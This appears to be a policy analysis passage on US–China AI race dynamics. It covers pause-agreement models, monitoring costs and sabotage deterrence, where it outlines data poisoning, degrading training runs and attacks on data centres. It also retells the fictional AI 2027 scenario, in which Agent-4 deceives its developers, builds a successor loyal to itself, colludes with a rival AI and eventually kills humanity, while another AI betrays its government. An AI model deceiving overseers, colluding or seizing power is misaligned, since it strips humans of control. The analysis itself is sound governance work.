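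*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of the AI, and pausing carries none. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and both states lose C in a catastrophe. W is the winner's advantage, which can range from 0, if losing does no harm, to 1, if the winner takes everything.

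A simplified version shows how W matters. Suppose that the states are equally capable, that each has an even chance of winning if both pause, and that a state that races against a paused rival always wins unless it loses control. A joint pause is then worth 1 − W/2 to each state, and racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is better if

C > (W/2 − 0.15) / 0.15

When the winner takes everything (W = 1), a state prefers a joint pause only if it regards catastrophe as more than 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. When W is 0.7, the threshold falls to 1.3. When W is below 0.3, a state prefers the pause even if the only harm from catastrophe is the lost victory. In the full model, a pause is also easier to sustain when neither state is sure that superintelligence is possible.

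In the full model, a small gap between the states makes a race more likely, because either can win by cutting corners. With a larger gap, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower races to overtake it. But a close rival can also reduce W, because the winner gains less if the loser is only a few months behind and keeps its nuclear weapons. Both states then have less reason to run risks. Which effect is stronger depends on whether a small gap is enough to overrule a rival, which is the unresolved question behind premise 4.

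### How long an agreement could last

Even if both countries preferred a pause, each would want to know that it could respond in time if the other cheated. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how long a timely response would remain possible. Under the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and each pays for monitoring. The values to each country are as follows.

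| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Advancing secretly, with no response in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| Waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

If monitors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. A country gains nothing on average by cheating when the chance of getting caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. This is a low standard, since at that threshold cheating would still succeed 68% of the time.

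Monitors have to uncover a secret programme before the follower catches up with the paused leader. At the start, catching up takes 12 months, and monitoring that would uncover a secret programme after 31 months on average is enough. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After a year of pausing, a cheating follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. By then the monitoring has to be more than twice as intensive as at the start, and its cost has risen from 0.86 to 1.8. Each country gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither would pay for the monitoring.

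In the main example, the agreement is worth keeping until month 18.9. The capability gap hasn't changed by then, so neither government could tell from test scores that the agreement was about to fail.

| Change to the main example | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|
| None | month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do equal, verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
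| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| Computing power doubles every three months | month 10.9 |
| Follower gets 41% of its progress from the leader, instead of 81% | month 2.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | never starts |

The follower is six months behind in every row. In the last row, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, which is too little time to detect cheating on terms both countries would accept. It is therefore easier to reach an agreement with a dependent follower than with a self-sufficient one. Measures against copying lengthen the time available if they only slow the follower down, but shorten it if they push the follower to do its own research.

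Gan chose the outcome values for illustration, and the dates are sensitive to them. When he uses the catastrophe risks from his own scenario instead, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so the leader's threat to restart isn't believable.

The benefit of a joint pause depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If it can, a pause of 24 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other country keeps going until it finishes too, the chance after the same pause is 79%. An agreement to pause may therefore do little unless it also covers what happens afterwards.

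### Sabotage as a deterrent

A follower that can't get an agreement could try to stop the leader by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this threat already restrains states. Any country that came close to AI dominance would endanger its rivals, whether it kept control of its system or lost it, so the rivals would disable the project first. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

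The attacks Hendrycks and colleagues describe start with spying. A rival's agents could then bribe or blackmail insiders to corrupt the training data, or its hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and wouldn't stop insiders or hackers. To keep attacks limited, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make their red lines clear, put data centres far from cities and accept inspections.

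A close race makes small acts of sabotage more valuable. An attack that delays the leader by three months halves a six-month lead but barely affects a five-year one. Sabotage could also put the follower in front, which gives the former leader the same reason to attack. But a follower that expects to win the race has less reason to risk a war, and Katzke and Futerman treat that expectation as one of the few conditions under which a country could race without provoking an attack.

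The rival first has to know there is something to attack. Satellites can show a large data centre but not what its chips are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments watching chips and buildings could miss a breakthrough in algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on AI companies is easy, since a single flaw in their messaging software or phones could be enough. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, partly because neither side could verify it, but spies good enough to trigger a well-aimed attack could presumably also detect many violations of a treaty.

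A mistaken estimate could be harmful in either direction. A government that underestimates its rival, as the United States did before the first Soviet bomb, will not attack in time, while one that overestimates it may bomb a data centre that was serving ordinary customers.

Choosing when to attack is also difficult. Early in the race, the leader's project looks much like commercial AI development, so attacking it would look like unprovoked aggression. By the time the danger is obvious, it may be too late to attack. In the earlier example of runaway growth, the leader went from twice to seven times as capable as the follower in five months. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis similarly objected that AI research by AI could accelerate too quickly for a rival to recognise it and respond. Gan's figures show the same problem at a slower pace. If a follower starts cheating a year into a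 pause and the leader takes ten months to find out, the follower will by then have been ahead for more than a month.

Sabotage is most useful for delaying a training run, which could give the two sides time to negotiate, as Hendrycks and colleagues intend. It is a poor last resort once training has finished, because the owner can copy the model's parameters to other sites, and an attack on one data centre would then not remove the model.

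### *AI 2027* as a bargaining case

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, combines theft, sabotage, haste and bargaining. Its events are invented, so they are not evidence of what will happen, but they show how a weaker system could affect the outcome without catching up.

The fictional American company OpenBrain leads, and its Chinese rival DeepCent is about six months behind. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the parameters of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. The American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because much of China's computing power is by then at a heavily protected site. OpenBrain has more chips and moves ahead again with better models. By October, DeepCent is two months behind.

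OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it for research. If OpenBrain stops, DeepCent could overtake it within months. The story has a different ending for each decision.

In the "race" ending, the committee gives up none of the lead for safety, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to weaker models whose reasoning people can read, and builds safer ones from there. OpenBrain loses much of its lead this way, and the government compensates by giving it the computing power of the other American companies.

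In both endings, the American and Chinese systems make a deal, and the weaker Chinese system gets a share. The political scientist James Fearon explained the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually some division that both prefer to fighting. Suppose a war would destroy 30% of the total and the leader would win 80% of the time. By fighting, the leader can expect 56% of the original total and the follower 14%. Both do better with any deal that gives the follower between 14% and 44%. If the leader would win 99% of the time, the follower would accept as little as 0.7%, and the leader would give up at most 30.7%.

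Fearon also explained that such deals fail because a side that is getting stronger can't easily promise not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. A lead in AI that grows every month makes this problem severe. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the two systems solve it by designing a joint successor that serves them both, but human governments have no comparable way to bind themselves.

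Neither deal gives China's government a secure share. In the race ending, neither system serves its country, and the AIs eventually kill humanity. In the slowdown ending, the American system serves the people who control it, but the Chinese one betrays its government in return for resources in distant space. A follower that hurries to stay close may build a system that is strong enough to bargain with the leader but pursues its own interests when it does.

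### Harder domination and greater haste

Whether a close rival makes the world safer depends partly on who the rival is. The close rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic does little to protect other countries from American domination, since the American government could use both companies' systems, but it still gives both companies a reason to hurry. That haste is easier to reduce than haste between rivals under different governments, because one government could impose the same waiting period on both companies. Amodei notes that companies may need government help to coordinate their pace, because some ways of doing so are legally difficult.

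A close Chinese rival does more to prevent domination, because it shortens the time in which the United States could use an advantage and keeps enough power to demand a share in any settlement. But no government can order both countries to slow down, so they would need an agreement. In Gan's model, an agreement is hardest to sustain when the follower stays close through its own research.

A larger American lead would reduce the pressure to hurry only if the leader used it for safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader does so automatically because it gains nothing from being further ahead. Real governments and companies may want the extra power or income, and Qian found no agreement on when they would have enough. A policy that widens the lead without a commitment to use it for safety could make domination easier and leave the pressure to hurry unchanged.

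The two effects also occur at different times. Haste affects every model developers train during the race, including the ones they are training now. The protection against domination matters only later, when somebody has a system powerful enough to dominate others, and it works only if the follower controls its own system.
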